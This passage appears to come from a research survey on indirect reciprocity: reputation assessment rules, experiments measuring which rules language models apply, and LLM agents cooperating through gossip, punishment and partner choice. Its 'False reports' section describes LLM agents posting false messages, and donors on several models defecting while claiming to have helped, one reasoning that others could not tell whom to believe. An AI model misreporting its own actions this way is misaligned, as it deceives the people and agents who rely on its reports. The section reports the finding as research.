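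The first judgment lets people who have lost their good reputation regain it, and the third protects those who punish defectors. The first two apply to both good and bad donors, so the three judgments together settle five of the eight cases. Each of the other three cases can be judged good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. These include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring or shunning, because both give a donor a bad reputation for a justified refusal.

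### When opinions are private

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that reputations are public. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) likens this to a central authority that updates a donor's reputation after each act, and everyone adopts the result. A marketplace that keeps one rating for each AI agent would work this way. Reputations are private when people judge for themselves, as agents would if each kept its own notes on past partners. Observers can then disagree because they saw different acts or because one of them misread an act.

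Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, worked out how far a single disagreement can spread. Suppose that 50 players use stern judging and see every act. They all think well of one another, except that Ann wrongly believes Ben is bad. Nobody makes any further mistakes. If Ben is soon a donor, he helps someone, Ann approves, and the disagreement ends. But events can also take another course:

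1. Carla helps Ben. Everyone else approves, but Ann sees Carla helping a bad person, so she now thinks that Carla is bad too.
2. Ann has a chance to help Ben and refuses. She believes that this was right. The other 49 players see her refuse a good person and decide that she is bad.
3. The others refuse to help Ann and approve of one another for it. Ann still considers herself good, so she condemns each player who refuses her.
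4. Eventually Ann thinks that everyone else is bad, and they all think that she is. She sees them help only people she condemns, and they see her refuse only people they respect. No later act can change anyone's mind.

The chance of this outcome is 1 in N for a population of N, or 2% here. When the players return to agreement, they need N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) − N interactions on average, or about 175. Under simple standing, they always return to agreement, after only about 50 interactions. Ann would not have condemned Carla for helping Ben, and Ben could have cleared his name by helping anyone.

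Players usually make new mistakes long before they recover from the first one. In the main simulations, each bystander had a 90% chance of seeing an act, and anyone who saw it had a 5% chance of misreading it. With 50 players, this produced more than two new mistakes per interaction on average, or about 400 in the time that stern judging needs to recover from one. Opinions under stern judging eventually became random, so players could no longer distinguish cooperators from defectors.

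Hilbe and colleagues then let each of the leading eight compete with unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. Players imitated one another by the Fermi rule, with b = 5 and c = 1. The table lists the three judgments on which the leading eight differ, and then the share of time each strategy prevailed.

| Rule | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Share of time |
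|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | good | good | bad | 30% |
| L2, consistent standing | bad | good | bad | 89% |
| L3, simple standing | good | good | good | 0.5% |
| L4 | good | bad | good | 0.1% |
| L5 | bad | good | good | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | bad | bad | good | 0% |
| L7, staying | good | bad | bad | 24% |
| L8, judging | bad | bad | bad | 50% |

L3 to L6 all failed. Under these four rules, a bad donor becomes good by refusing to help a bad recipient, so defectors can earn good reputations just by refusing to help one another. In mixed populations, players using these rules judged unconditional defectors to be good between 31% and 50% of the time. Simple standing therefore loses to defectors, even though it recovers quickly from disagreements. L8 survived half the time, but only because its players condemned everyone and never helped, which made them behave exactly like defectors.

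Consistent standing did best, but cooperation under it rarely exceeded 65% because disagreements took a long time to clear. The rule may also lose to a variant that differs from it in a single judgment. Pires and colleagues found a similar reversal among rules they measured in language models. The rule closest to stern judging produced the most cooperation when reputations were public and the least when they were private.

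### Restoring agreement

In Hilbe and colleagues' model, players form opinions without talking to one another, but real people gossip. A 2007 experiment by Sommerfeld and colleagues found that gossip can change people's beliefs and align their behavior even when they have all seen the same events. Rules that fail when opinions are private may therefore work among people who discuss what they saw. Gossip can also spread false accusations, so it helps most when listeners can check it.

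An institution can create agreement about reputations by keeping one record that everyone uses. The record does not have to be perfectly accurate. If it wrongly lists Ben as bad, Ann and Carla both refuse to help him and approve of each other's refusals, and he regains his good reputation the next time he helps a good person. But a biased record-keeper misleads the whole population at once.

A suitable degree of tolerance among observers can also remove disagreements without public monitoring, according to 2024 work by Michel-Mata and colleagues that Jiang and colleagues cite. Suppose that observers misread 5% of acts and condemn people only after seeing them refuse twice in a row. The chance of condemning someone who helped both times falls from 5% to 0.25%, while the chance of catching someone who refused both times falls only from 95% to about 90%. But defectors get an extra round of help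 before anyone refuses them.

Reputations can also be graded instead of simply good or bad, so that one misread act changes an opinion only a little. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) analyzes reputations and donations that vary continuously. Missing some observations mostly affects how a population approaches its long-run state. But if observers respond too weakly to new behavior, or donors respond too weakly to reputations, cooperation needs a larger benefit relative to its cost. Gradual judgment therefore protects people from errors but weakens their incentive to help. The analysis starts from a population that already cooperates, so it does not explain how cooperation could begin among defectors.

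### Groups of more than two

Many joint projects have several participants, some with good reputations and some with bad ones. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies such groups in the public goods game. It looks for combinations of an assessment rule and a strategy that sustain cooperation and no other strategy can invade. For groups of three, with contributions doubled, it finds 656 such combinations. Only 128 were still stable when the multiplier fell to 1.1, and those 128 earned more than 90% of the highest possible payoff.

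Wei and colleagues summarize the principle shared by these 128 rules as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players should contribute if both partners are good, and a good player should withhold a contribution if exactly one partner is bad. An assessment rule for groups of three covers 12 cases. The principle determines five of them and leaves seven open, which gives 2⁷ = 128 rules. For pairs, it determines five of eight cases, and the three left open give the leading eight.

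Players stop contributing because of one person with a bad reputation because they cannot withhold a public good from that person alone. If they waited until most of the group was bad, free riders would benefit in the meantime. This strictness becomes a bigger drawback as groups grow. If 96% of people have good reputations, a player with two partners finds both good 92% of the time, but a player with nine partners finds all of them good only 69% of the time. Wei and colleagues tested the principle in groups of three and four.

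Groups can also become trapped in a state where almost everyone has a bad reputation. This happened with 12 of the 128 combinations, all of which made it hard for players with bad reputations to recover when good reputations were rare. Once the share of good reputations fell below a tipping point, it kept falling. With pairs, a population instead reaches the same long-run level wherever it starts. Wei and colleagues suggest giving people a fair second chance and preventing false accusations. The trap disappears if observers do not wrongly condemn people much more often than they wrongly approve of them. These results assume that reputations are public, and private disagreements about them could make matters worse.

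### When cooperation changes the environment

The models so far keep b and c fixed, but people's behavior can change what cooperation is worth. If everyone overfishes, for example, the stock shrinks until survival depends on restraint. Jiang and colleagues represent the state of such a resource by n, from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (abundant). Helping costs nc and refusing costs (1 − n)c, so the net cost of helping is (2n − 1)c. This equals c at n = 1 and c/2 at n = 0.75, and it is negative when n is below one half. The resource recovers if the share of cooperative acts exceeds 1/(1 + θ), where θ measures how strongly the resource responds to cooperation. At θ = 3, the threshold is one quarter.

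Under stern judging with a permanently abundant resource, either discriminators or defectors can win, depending on how many of each there are at the start. When the resource responded to behavior, discriminators won from every starting point (with b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 3). If defectors take over, they deplete the resource until refusing to help leaves a player worse off than helping, and discriminators can then return. Under image scoring, defectors could still win.

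In a contest between groups with different assessment rules, stern judging was generally the strongest. Image scoring could beat shunning when the resource was permanently scarce, because players who shun lose too many potential partners.

The population's escape from defection depends heavily on the assumption that scarcity lowers the payoff from refusing to cooperate. In a real fishery, scarcity may instead tempt each crew to take the last fish before another crew does. Jiang and colleagues also have one observer in each group share a verdict with all the other members, so stern judging avoids most of the private disagreements that made it fail in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations.

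### Learning to protect a reputation

An agent that learns by trial and error may not discover that a good reputation benefits it, because the reward for helping comes later, from third parties, and only after others have judged the act. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single learning agent could fit into a population that already followed the simple standing or stern judging norm. Donors chose how much to give, and recipients then sent a signal that became part of the donor's reputation.

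Four existing learning methods failed whenever success required treating good and bad recipients differently. Their agents settled on the same action toward everyone. Lin and colleagues' own method models the other players from their public behavior, then calculates how a change in the agent's action would affect their judgments of the agent and, through those, the help it later receives. This agent learned to treat good and bad recipients differently and reached 99% of the benchmark for full cooperation.

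The agent had an advantage because everyone else already rewarded good reputations. Starting a reputation system among learners is harder. Lin and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues in which learning agents could see public reputation labels. Cooperation emerged only when some agents had a fixed strategy from the start or the learning process included an extra reward.

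## Which reputation rules language models use

People and AI agents can let a language model judge others for them, for example by asking it whether a stranger's record makes the stranger trustworthy. If many of them ask the same model, its rule becomes the whole population's rule.

### Extracting a rule from a model

Pires and colleagues measured the assessment rules of 21 language models. Each prompt described a donor and a recipient, stated that the model had earlier thought the recipient good or bad, and reported whether the donor helped. The model then had to call the donor "good" or "bad". A rule must cover four cases, since the donor either helps or doesn't and the recipient is either good or bad. For each case, the researchers combined five phrasings, 16 names and nine contexts, such as a request for money to buy food, to make 10,800 prompts, or 43,200 in total.

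The average answer in each case is the probability that the model approves of the donor. A rule is therefore a list of four probabilities of approval, for when the donor helps a good recipient, refuses a good one, helps a bad one and refuses a bad one. Image scoring is (1, 0, 1, 0), simple standing is (1, 0, 1, 1), shunning is (1, 0, 0, 0) and stern judging is (1, 0, 0, 1). Most models fell between these rules. The table shows how often ten of the models approved of the donor in the last three cases.

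| Model | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0% | 100% | 3% | image scoring |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 96% | 14% | image scoring |
| Phi-4 | 3% | 100% | 53% | image scoring or simple standing |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 100% | 62% | simple standing |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 100% | 69% | simple standing |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25% | 97% | 73% | simple standing |
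| Grok 2 | 0% | 72% | 51% | none |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 46% | 1% | image scoring or shunning |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 27% | 83% | stern judging |
| Llama 2 7B | 85% | 100% | 84% | none; approves of nearly everyone |

Nineteen of the 21 models always approved of helping good recipients, and only Llama 2 7B usually approved of refusing them. In more than 95% of cases, fifteen models also approved of helping a bad recipient. The models disagreed most about donors who refuse a bad recipient, the judgment that separates simple standing from image scoring.

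Within most model families, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring towards simple standing, so they took more account of who the recipient was. The Llama and Gemma families did not. Models with similar training can still use different rules, as the two Claude models did. The newest model in the study dates from February 2025, so the figures are for models that are now several generations old.

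Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to label a donor good or bad, particularly when the donor had refused to help. Their averages for such donors therefore include only the cases in which they gave a judgment.

### From judgments to cooperation

Pires and colleagues put the four probabilities into an evolutionary model to find out how each rule would affect a population. The population's 100 members play the donation game, and each always helps, never helps, or helps only those with a good reputation. Everyone else observes each act and judges it as the language model would. Donors who mean to help fail 1% of the time, and observers record the wrong reputation 1% of the time. Members copy one another's strategies by the Fermi rule with β = 1 and occasionally switch to a random strategy.

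The result is a cooperation index, the long-run average share of encounters in which the donor helps. The averages given earlier for public reputations, from 0.96 under stern judging to 0.24 under shunning, are values of this index. The index averages over the rise and fall of strategies, so image scoring can reach 0.51 even though it cannot resist every invader.

Most of the 21 models lie between image scoring and simple standing, with an index between about 0.5 and 0.75. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to the maximum. GPT-4o is close to simple standing but did worse than that suggests, because it approved of 20% of refusals to good recipients. Small differences in easy cases like this one can matter as much as large differences in hard cases. In a population of mostly good people, someone who always defects would keep a good reputation about a fifth of the time under GPT-4o's judgments, but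 almost never under Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

The ranking reverses when reputations are private. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's rule fell almost to zero, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule kept it at a moderate level. Observers who use image scoring judge a donor only by what the donor did, so disagreeing about the recipient cannot make them disagree about the donor. Newer models' shift towards simple standing therefore helps populations that share one record of reputations but harms those that do not.

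Gossip connects the two settings by reducing disagreement. In the evolutionary model, a randomly chosen member adopts another member's opinion, and after t exchanges per person, disagreement falls to e^(−t) of its initial level. One exchange per person leaves 37% of the disagreement, and three leave 5%. Agents that use the same language model still need gossip, because two agents with different notes about a recipient will give the model different prompts.

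The evolutionary model assumes that everybody consults the same language model and accepts its verdict, but real populations would use several and sometimes ignore them. The index is therefore best used to compare rules, not to forecast how much people would cooperate.

### Names, contexts and instructions

A model's rule also depends on details that should be irrelevant. Changing the gender or region suggested by the names moved the average approval rate by up to almost ten percentage points. On average, the models were more lenient when a woman refused to help a man than when a man refused to help a woman. Context had a larger effect. When the prompt named a specific kind of help and stated its cost and benefit, models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient than when it mentioned only unspecified help.

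Pires and colleagues then added an instruction to the prompts and tested four models again:

- When told that the goal was to maximize cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of helping a bad recipient rose from 62% to 87%, and its approval of refusing one fell from 70% to 44%.
- When asked whether their opinion rewarded cooperation and discouraged refusals, models condemned refusals more often. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of refusing a bad recipient fell to 30%.
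- When asked what they would have done in the donor's place, Phi-4 moved towards simple standing and Llama 3.1 8B towards shunning.
- When asked to imagine that everyone judged as they did, Llama 3.1 8B condemned nearly everybody. Its approval of helping a good recipient dropped from 85% to 2%.

The first result suggests that stating the goal may not improve a rule. When told the goal, the models praised all help and condemned all refusals. That rule suits private reputations, but with a public record, simple standing and stern judging produce more cooperation, and both require approving of some refusals.

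### Judging people in groups

Wei and colleagues tested two later models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the three-player public goods game. They described the game, a player's action, and the reputations of that player and the two partners, then asked whether the action deserved approval. They called the actions X and Y so the models would not respond to the words "cooperate" and "defect", and ran each case 50 times.

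With only this information, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every case, which is close to image scoring. GPT-4o had approved of most refusals to help a bad recipient, but it was judging a story about Alice asking for food, which differs a good deal from an abstract game with two partners. The contrast therefore does not show that OpenAI's models have returned to a simpler rule.

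The researchers also tried two prompts with more background. In one, they listed the features the leading eight share. In the other, they explained that the aim was a norm that sustains cooperation and resists free riding, and that withholding could be acceptable. Both prompts made the models more willing to approve of withholding, mostly when both partners had bad reputations. When exactly one partner had a bad reputation, the models approved of withholding in only a minority of runs.

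That case decides whether cooperation is stable under the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". Suppose three players each contribute 1, and the total is doubled and shared equally. If all contribute, each gains 1. If one stops, the free rider gains 4/3 and each contributor gains 1/3. The models would usually give a bad reputation to a contributor who withdrew in response, so contributors have a reason to stay and the free rider continues to profit. The models were reluctant to approve of withdrawal even though both background prompts revealed part of the answer.

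### When gossip can support cooperation

Judging a story is different from acting on a reputation when help costs something. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had language-model agents play the donation game and judge one another through a procedure called ALIGN:

1. Two agents meet, and the donor decides whether to help. Nobody else sees the decision.
2. The recipient picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a public message about the donor.
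3. The message joins a permanent log that every agent can read.
4. Both agents write a private reflection, which they can consult later along with their own past encounters.

No two agents meet more than once, so a donor cannot expect the recipient to return the favor. Agents alternate between giving and receiving. Their instructions describe them as self-interested and state a discount factor γ, the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps for each round of delay.

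Zhu and colleagues worked out when such agents could cooperate in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by switching at any point in the game. If the game has a known last round, all agents defect throughout, even when everyone sees every act, by the same backward reasoning that rules out cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the game has no known end but only the recipient learns what the donor did, all agents defect again. Helping doesn't change how donors are treated later, so they do better by c if they refuse.

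Cooperation becomes possible when the game has no known end and everyone sees every act. Suppose that any defection ends all help. A donor who helps now will receive help in the next round, give it in the round after, and so on, which is worth

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

A donor who refuses gets 0 from then on, so helping is at least as good as refusing when γ ≥ c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.2. Helping is worth 2 at γ = 0.5 and about −0.5 at γ = 0.1.

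The last proposition replaces public observation with public messages and gives the same threshold, provided that recipients report honestly. Recipients have no incentive either to lie or to be honest, because a message changes only the donor's future. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the proposition shows that gossip can support cooperation, but not whether agents will reach it.

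The strategy used in the proof has the same weakness as image scoring. A donor who refuses to help a known defector gets a bad report, so the donor would do better to help whenever γ is above c/b. Simple standing would avoid this problem and keep the same threshold.

### Agents with and without gossip

In the experiments, nine agents running on the same model played 36 rounds with b = 5 and c = 1. Each pair met once, and each agent was the donor four times. In the version without a known end, the instructions said the game would continue indefinitely. The table gives the share of donors who helped, averaged over five runs. Zhu and colleagues class the first four models as reasoning models and the others as chat models. The discount factor is 0.99 except in the last column.

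| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known end | Gossip, no known end, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
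| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |

In theory, cooperation is possible only in the second column of figures. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini matched the theory almost perfectly. GPT-4o Mini helped whenever there was gossip, even when a good reputation could not make up for what it gave away. Its users would gain as long as all the other agents did the same, but defectors could exploit it. Other work has found reasoning models more prone to free riding, and these results suggest one explanation, which is that such models help when the rules reward helping.

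The agents had a good deal of guidance. The researchers told them that future partners could act on the messages, and asked them whether a different choice would raise their total payoff. In the main experiments, the researchers also explained how to find an equilibrium. Without that explanation, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini still helped every time, while the helping rate fell from 73% to 46% for Kimi K2 and from 94% to 58% for Llama 4 Maverick. It rose from 60% to 91% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the researchers removed the reflections instead, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 stopped helping, but all four chat models helped more than 90% of the time.

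The words in the messages mattered too. In another test, recipients could send only a 0 or a 1. Cooperation fell sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the two signals. Even after the researchers defined the signals, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages. When full messages were allowed, reasoning models mostly criticized the donor after a defection, whereas chat models mostly wrote neutral comments.

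Zhu and colleagues also built a market in which six sellers chose between high and low quality and six buyers could review them. Low-quality products are cheaper to make. Customized products cost buyers more and are worth buying only if their quality is high. With reviews, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's sellers raised their share of high-quality products from 11% to 99%, and its buyers raised their share of customized purchases from 8% to 95%. GPT-4o Mini's sellers reached only 13% high quality, even though the model had readily helped others in the donation game.

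### False reports

Some agents wrote false messages without being told to. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked a defector for cooperating, and one running on Qwen3 accused a donor who had just helped it. Cooperation persisted despite some false messages because agents could compare the log with their own experience.

The researchers then added agents designed to behave badly. One always defected and never posted a message, and the others helped it less and less as reports of its behavior accumulated. In a separate test, two colluding agents always defected, praised each other and made false accusations against everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. This was a mild test, however, because there were only two liars among several honest agents, so honest reports outnumbered false ones.

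Cooperation suffered more when donors could publish their own account of what they had done. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner still helped every time and always reported honestly, and o4-mini changed little. But cooperation fell from 94% to 15% with Llama 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% with Kimi K2, and from 69% to zero with Qwen3. Donors using these three models often defected and claimed to have helped. In one reflection, a Qwen3 agent reasoned that the recipient would contradict it, but that others could not be sure whom to believe in the first round. Zhu and colleagues describe the procedure as robust to such reports, but this is true for five of the eight models.

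### Learning what a reputation is worth

The agents in these experiments could read about the value of a reputation in their instructions. Reinforcement learners have to discover it from the rewards they receive. Geng and colleagues calculated when they can do so if each agent knows a partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is good. Under image scoring, helping only good recipients is stable if

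γq > c/b.

The condition for imitators is q > c/b. Learners need better information because they discount the future help that a good reputation brings. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, q must exceed 0.37 for learners, compared with 0.33 for imitators. At γ = 0.3, even perfect information is not enough for learners.

This result makes image scoring look safer than it is. The agents always refused bad recipients and only had to learn whether to help good ones. They could not help defectors to protect their own scores, and the temptation to do so makes image scoring fragile.

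Geng and colleagues found that the cooperative strategies under the leading eight rules are stable when γ > c/b and agents nearly always know each other's reputations. This is almost the same threshold as in the gossip game. In simulations, agents that started as constant defectors learned to cooperate under each of the eight rules. The rule was fixed from the start, so the agents learned how to act under it without having to agree on one.

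Reaching a stable strategy is harder when the learner doesn't know how others form their judgments. The method of Lin and colleagues, described earlier, deals with this by estimating how others will respond. In the simplest case, the effect of giving slightly more is

−c + b × (change in reputation per unit given) × (change in help received per unit of reputation),

summed over later encounters.

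The agent used the same calculation to learn how to judge others. As a recipient, it sent a signal between 0 and 1 about each donor. It wasn't told that 1 meant good, and had to work out the signal's meaning from how others responded. It earned as much as it did when it had direct access to the other agents' rules.

### Behavior under observation

If agents care about their reputations, they should behave better when others can see what they do. *SODE* (Jung, Oh et al., 2026) tested this with five small open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each trial was a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger with a public score between −5 and +5. The researchers told the model in half the trials that its choice would be recorded for future opponents to see, and in the other half that its choice was anonymous.

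Publicity raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points among the three reasoning models and by 3.9 points among the two instruction-tuned models, which answer without extended reasoning. The opponent's reputation had a much larger effect. Cooperation was 53 points higher with high-scoring opponents than with low-scoring ones among the reasoning models, and 37 points higher among the instruction-tuned models. These small models readily used their opponents' reputations but did much less to protect their own. In anonymous trials, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against opponents with a perfect score of +5 than against those with +4, which suggests they exploited the most trustworthy partners.

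The public condition mentioned future opponents as well as the record, so the experiment cannot show whether the models responded to being seen or calculated the effect on later rounds. Their written reasoning in a repeated game shows why they may not make that calculation. The payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection. Qwen3 8B let p be the chance that its opponent would cooperate, and valued cooperating at 3p and defecting at 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1. Defecting is better for every p, but only because the calculation leaves out later rounds.

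Jung and colleagues therefore added a reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total. They measured how much more often the model cooperated with a generous opponent than with an exploitative one over 30 rounds. With the reminder, the gap grew from 53 to 80 points for Qwen3 8B. The reminder did not help Llama 3.1 8B, which still cooperated slightly more with the exploitative opponent.

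## Punishment, exclusion and who pays for them

Reputation works by leading agents to withhold help from free riders, but in a public goods game this also hurts the other contributors. Punishment targets only the free rider, but it usually lowers the punisher's payoff too, so someone must be willing to accept that loss.

### People pay to punish free riders

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested whether people punish free riders even when they have nothing to gain. Groups of four students played ten rounds. In each, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so the contributor lost a net 0.6 tokens while the group received 1.6 in total.

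The same people also played ten rounds with a second stage, in which they saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign punishment points. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30.

Selfish players would never use these points, and if everyone expected that, the second stage would change nothing. In the "stranger" sessions, players joined new random groups every round so that a punisher would almost certainly not benefit from the target's later behavior. In the "partner" sessions, the groups stayed together, but players could not track individual members from round to round. The table gives average contributions out of 20.

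| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of partners contributed everything they had. In the last round without it, 53% of the same people contributed nothing. Contributions rose in the first round that allowed punishment, before anybody had used it, so the threat alone had an effect. Players directed their punishment points at low contributors. Partners who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average, which took away about two thirds of their earnings.

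Fehr later called this behavior "altruistic punishment". Elster (2005) explains that a punisher who never meets the target again gains nothing if the target reforms, but third parties in later games may benefit. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger, which makes a threat believable even when carrying it out is against the punisher's interest. AI agents would need to get an equivalent disposition from their training or instructions.

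### The second-order free rider

A second-order free rider cooperates but leaves others to pay for punishing defectors. Suppose players in the same project contribute either all 20 tokens or none. Contributors give 20 and never punish. Punishers give 20 and also pay 5 tokens to take 15 from each defector in their group. Defectors give nothing.

| Group of four | Defector | Contributor | Punisher |
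|---|---|---|---|
| 3 contributors, 1 defector | 44 | 24 | – |
| 1 punisher, 2 contributors, 1 defector | 29 | 24 | 19 |
| 2 punishers, 1 contributor, 1 defector | 14 | 24 | 19 |
| 3 punishers, 1 defector | −1 | – | 19 |
| No defectors | – | 32 | 32 |

One punisher is enough to make defection a mistake for a player who thinks ahead, since the defector gets 29 but would have earned 32 by contributing. But the defector still earns more than anyone else in the group, so players who copy the highest earner will defect.

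Now suppose that a large population forms such groups at random, that defectors are rare, and that a share x of the population punishes. A defector meets 3x punishers on average and earns 44 − 45x, while nearly everyone else earns 32. Defectors therefore earn less than most others only if 45x > 12, that is, if punishers make up more than about 27% of the population.

Selection does not keep punishers above 27%. They earn 5 tokens less than contributors for every defector in their group. If defectors are a share y of the population, the gap averages 15y, or 0.15 tokens when y is 1%. The gap shrinks as defectors disappear, but punishers never earn more than contributors. Once no defectors are left, the two earn the same, and punishers can drift below 27% by chance, as Retaliators can among Mice.

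Punishers also have trouble spreading when they are rare. A lone punisher among three defectors ends the round with −7 tokens, while those defectors get 13 each and defectors in other groups get 20. Some theorists argue that competition between groups can keep punishers in a population (see the next section). Other proposed solutions work within a single population.

### Punishing those who do not punish

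In 1986 Robert Axelrod simulated agents that inherited how readily they broke a norm and how readily they punished violators they saw. The norm tended to collapse because punishing lowered the punisher's own score. Axelrod then added a metanorm, a rule that agents should also punish anyone who sees a violation and lets it pass. With the metanorm, the agents kept punishing and the norm held.

In the worked example, metapunishment could help because a contributor who doesn't punish a defector saves 5 tokens but loses 15 if just one other player punishes that omission at the same rate. But the metapunisher also gives up 5 tokens, which creates a third-order free rider who punishes defectors and leaves metapunishment to others. The burden is smaller at each level, because metapunishers lose nothing while everybody punishes defectors, but somebody must still be ready to bear it.

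Galán and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt Axelrod's simulation in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* and found that they could get the opposite results by running it for longer, slightly changing some parameters, or replacing some arbitrary assumptions. A metanorm may therefore hold for a while without being stable. Galán and Izquierdo recommend running such simulations many times and over long periods, and checking them against mathematical analysis. Their advice also applies to experiments with AI agents, some of which rest on a single run.

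Conformity may also sustain punishment. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd argued in 2001 that even a weak tendency to copy the majority can be enough, because the disadvantage it has to overcome is so small. Suppose that learners favor the more common of two behaviors as if it earned *a* extra tokens. If most people punish, punishing persists as long as *a* is greater than 15*y*, where *y* is the share of defectors. With 1% defectors, a bonus of just over 0.15 tokens is enough, and the punishers then keep defectors rare. Many people do punish free riders more readily when they believe that others punish too. However, the same tendency discourages punishment where most people don't punish.

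### Punishment can support any rule

None of these arguments depends on the rule being a good one. In 1992 Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that punishment can stabilize cooperation "or anything else". They studied what they called moralistic strategies, whose players follow a rule, punish those who break it, and punish those who fail to punish. If the punishment is heavier than the burden of the rule, players do better by obeying, whether or not the rule benefits anyone.

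If the rule in the worked example required everyone to destroy 12 of their 20 tokens each round instead of contributing to the shared project, the same punishment would protect it equally well. A violator would save 12 tokens and lose 45x on average, so violators would fail if 45x > 12. This is the same condition as for contributions to the project, so the threshold is again 27%. Yet members earn 32 tokens each when they all contribute to the project and only 8 when they all destroy tokens.

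Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), which describes a research project, notes that in human societies the sanctions that support cooperation also enforce rituals, food taboos, clothing customs and sometimes harmful practices. The plan is therefore to judge the norms that agents settle on against explicit standards of fairness.

Arbitrary rules can help a group learn to follow useful ones. In 2022 Raphael Köster and colleagues trained reinforcement learners to forage in a simulated world where one kind of berry was poisonous. The poison acted slowly, so it was hard for agents to learn from their own experience. A taboo on the berry helped. Eating it left a visible mark on an agent, and the others could punish that agent. When the researchers added a second taboo, on a harmless berry, agents learned to enforce and obey the useful taboo sooner because they got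 more practice at punishing.

Agents received a built-in reward for punishing marked agents, so enforcement was profitable and the second-order problem did not arise. The pointless taboo was also beneficial because it helped agents learn the useful one. In a population with only pointless taboos, the same skill at enforcement would be pure waste.

### Choosing partners

Exclusion can punish a defector without making anyone else worse off. A player who leaves a defector for a cooperator benefits from the move, so players have no reason to let others do the punishing.

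Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with reinforcement learners whose only reward was their own payoff. Two cooperators earned 3 each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator took 4 and left nothing. When the researchers paired agents at random, the agents soon learned to defect every time. In the other condition, each agent saw everyone's most recent action and picked a partner, who could not refuse. Cooperation then emerged in stages:

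1. At first the agents picked partners badly and learned to defect.
2. After about 2,500 episodes of training, they had learned to find cooperators, and exploited them.
3. Cooperators were now getting more games than defectors, so cooperating began to pay. From about 5,000 episodes, agents also learned to defect against exploiters.
4. By about 15,000 episodes, most encounters ended in mutual cooperation.

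Anastassacos and colleagues call the final strategy tit-for-tat, but it is closer to image scoring because agents respond to what their partner last did to anyone. An agent that has just punished an exploiter therefore looks like a defector to the next agent. Still, these agents needed no fixed strategies or extra reward to cooperate, unlike those in the same group's later work with reputation labels. When agents choose their partners, a good record brings more games right away, which makes its value easier to learn. With less random exploration, the agents struggled to reach the cooperative stage, and with more they reached it sooner but cooperated less.

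Language-model agents can also benefit from cutting ties. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods, losing 1 for every unit it made and gaining 3 for every unit it consumed of the other two. A trading partner could take the goods without delivering anything in return. Ng and Shen instructed every agent to care only about its own total. From round 51 onwards, they gradually added 16 programs that always cheated. The table shows what the average honest agent earned under six of the eight arrangements they compared.

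| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, before the cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation: a neutral program carries out the trade | 359 | 1,556 |
| Rewiring: agents cut and request links | 339 | 1,352 |
| Governance: a program fines and suspends | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 206 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions: pay 1 to take 3 | 189 | 685 |

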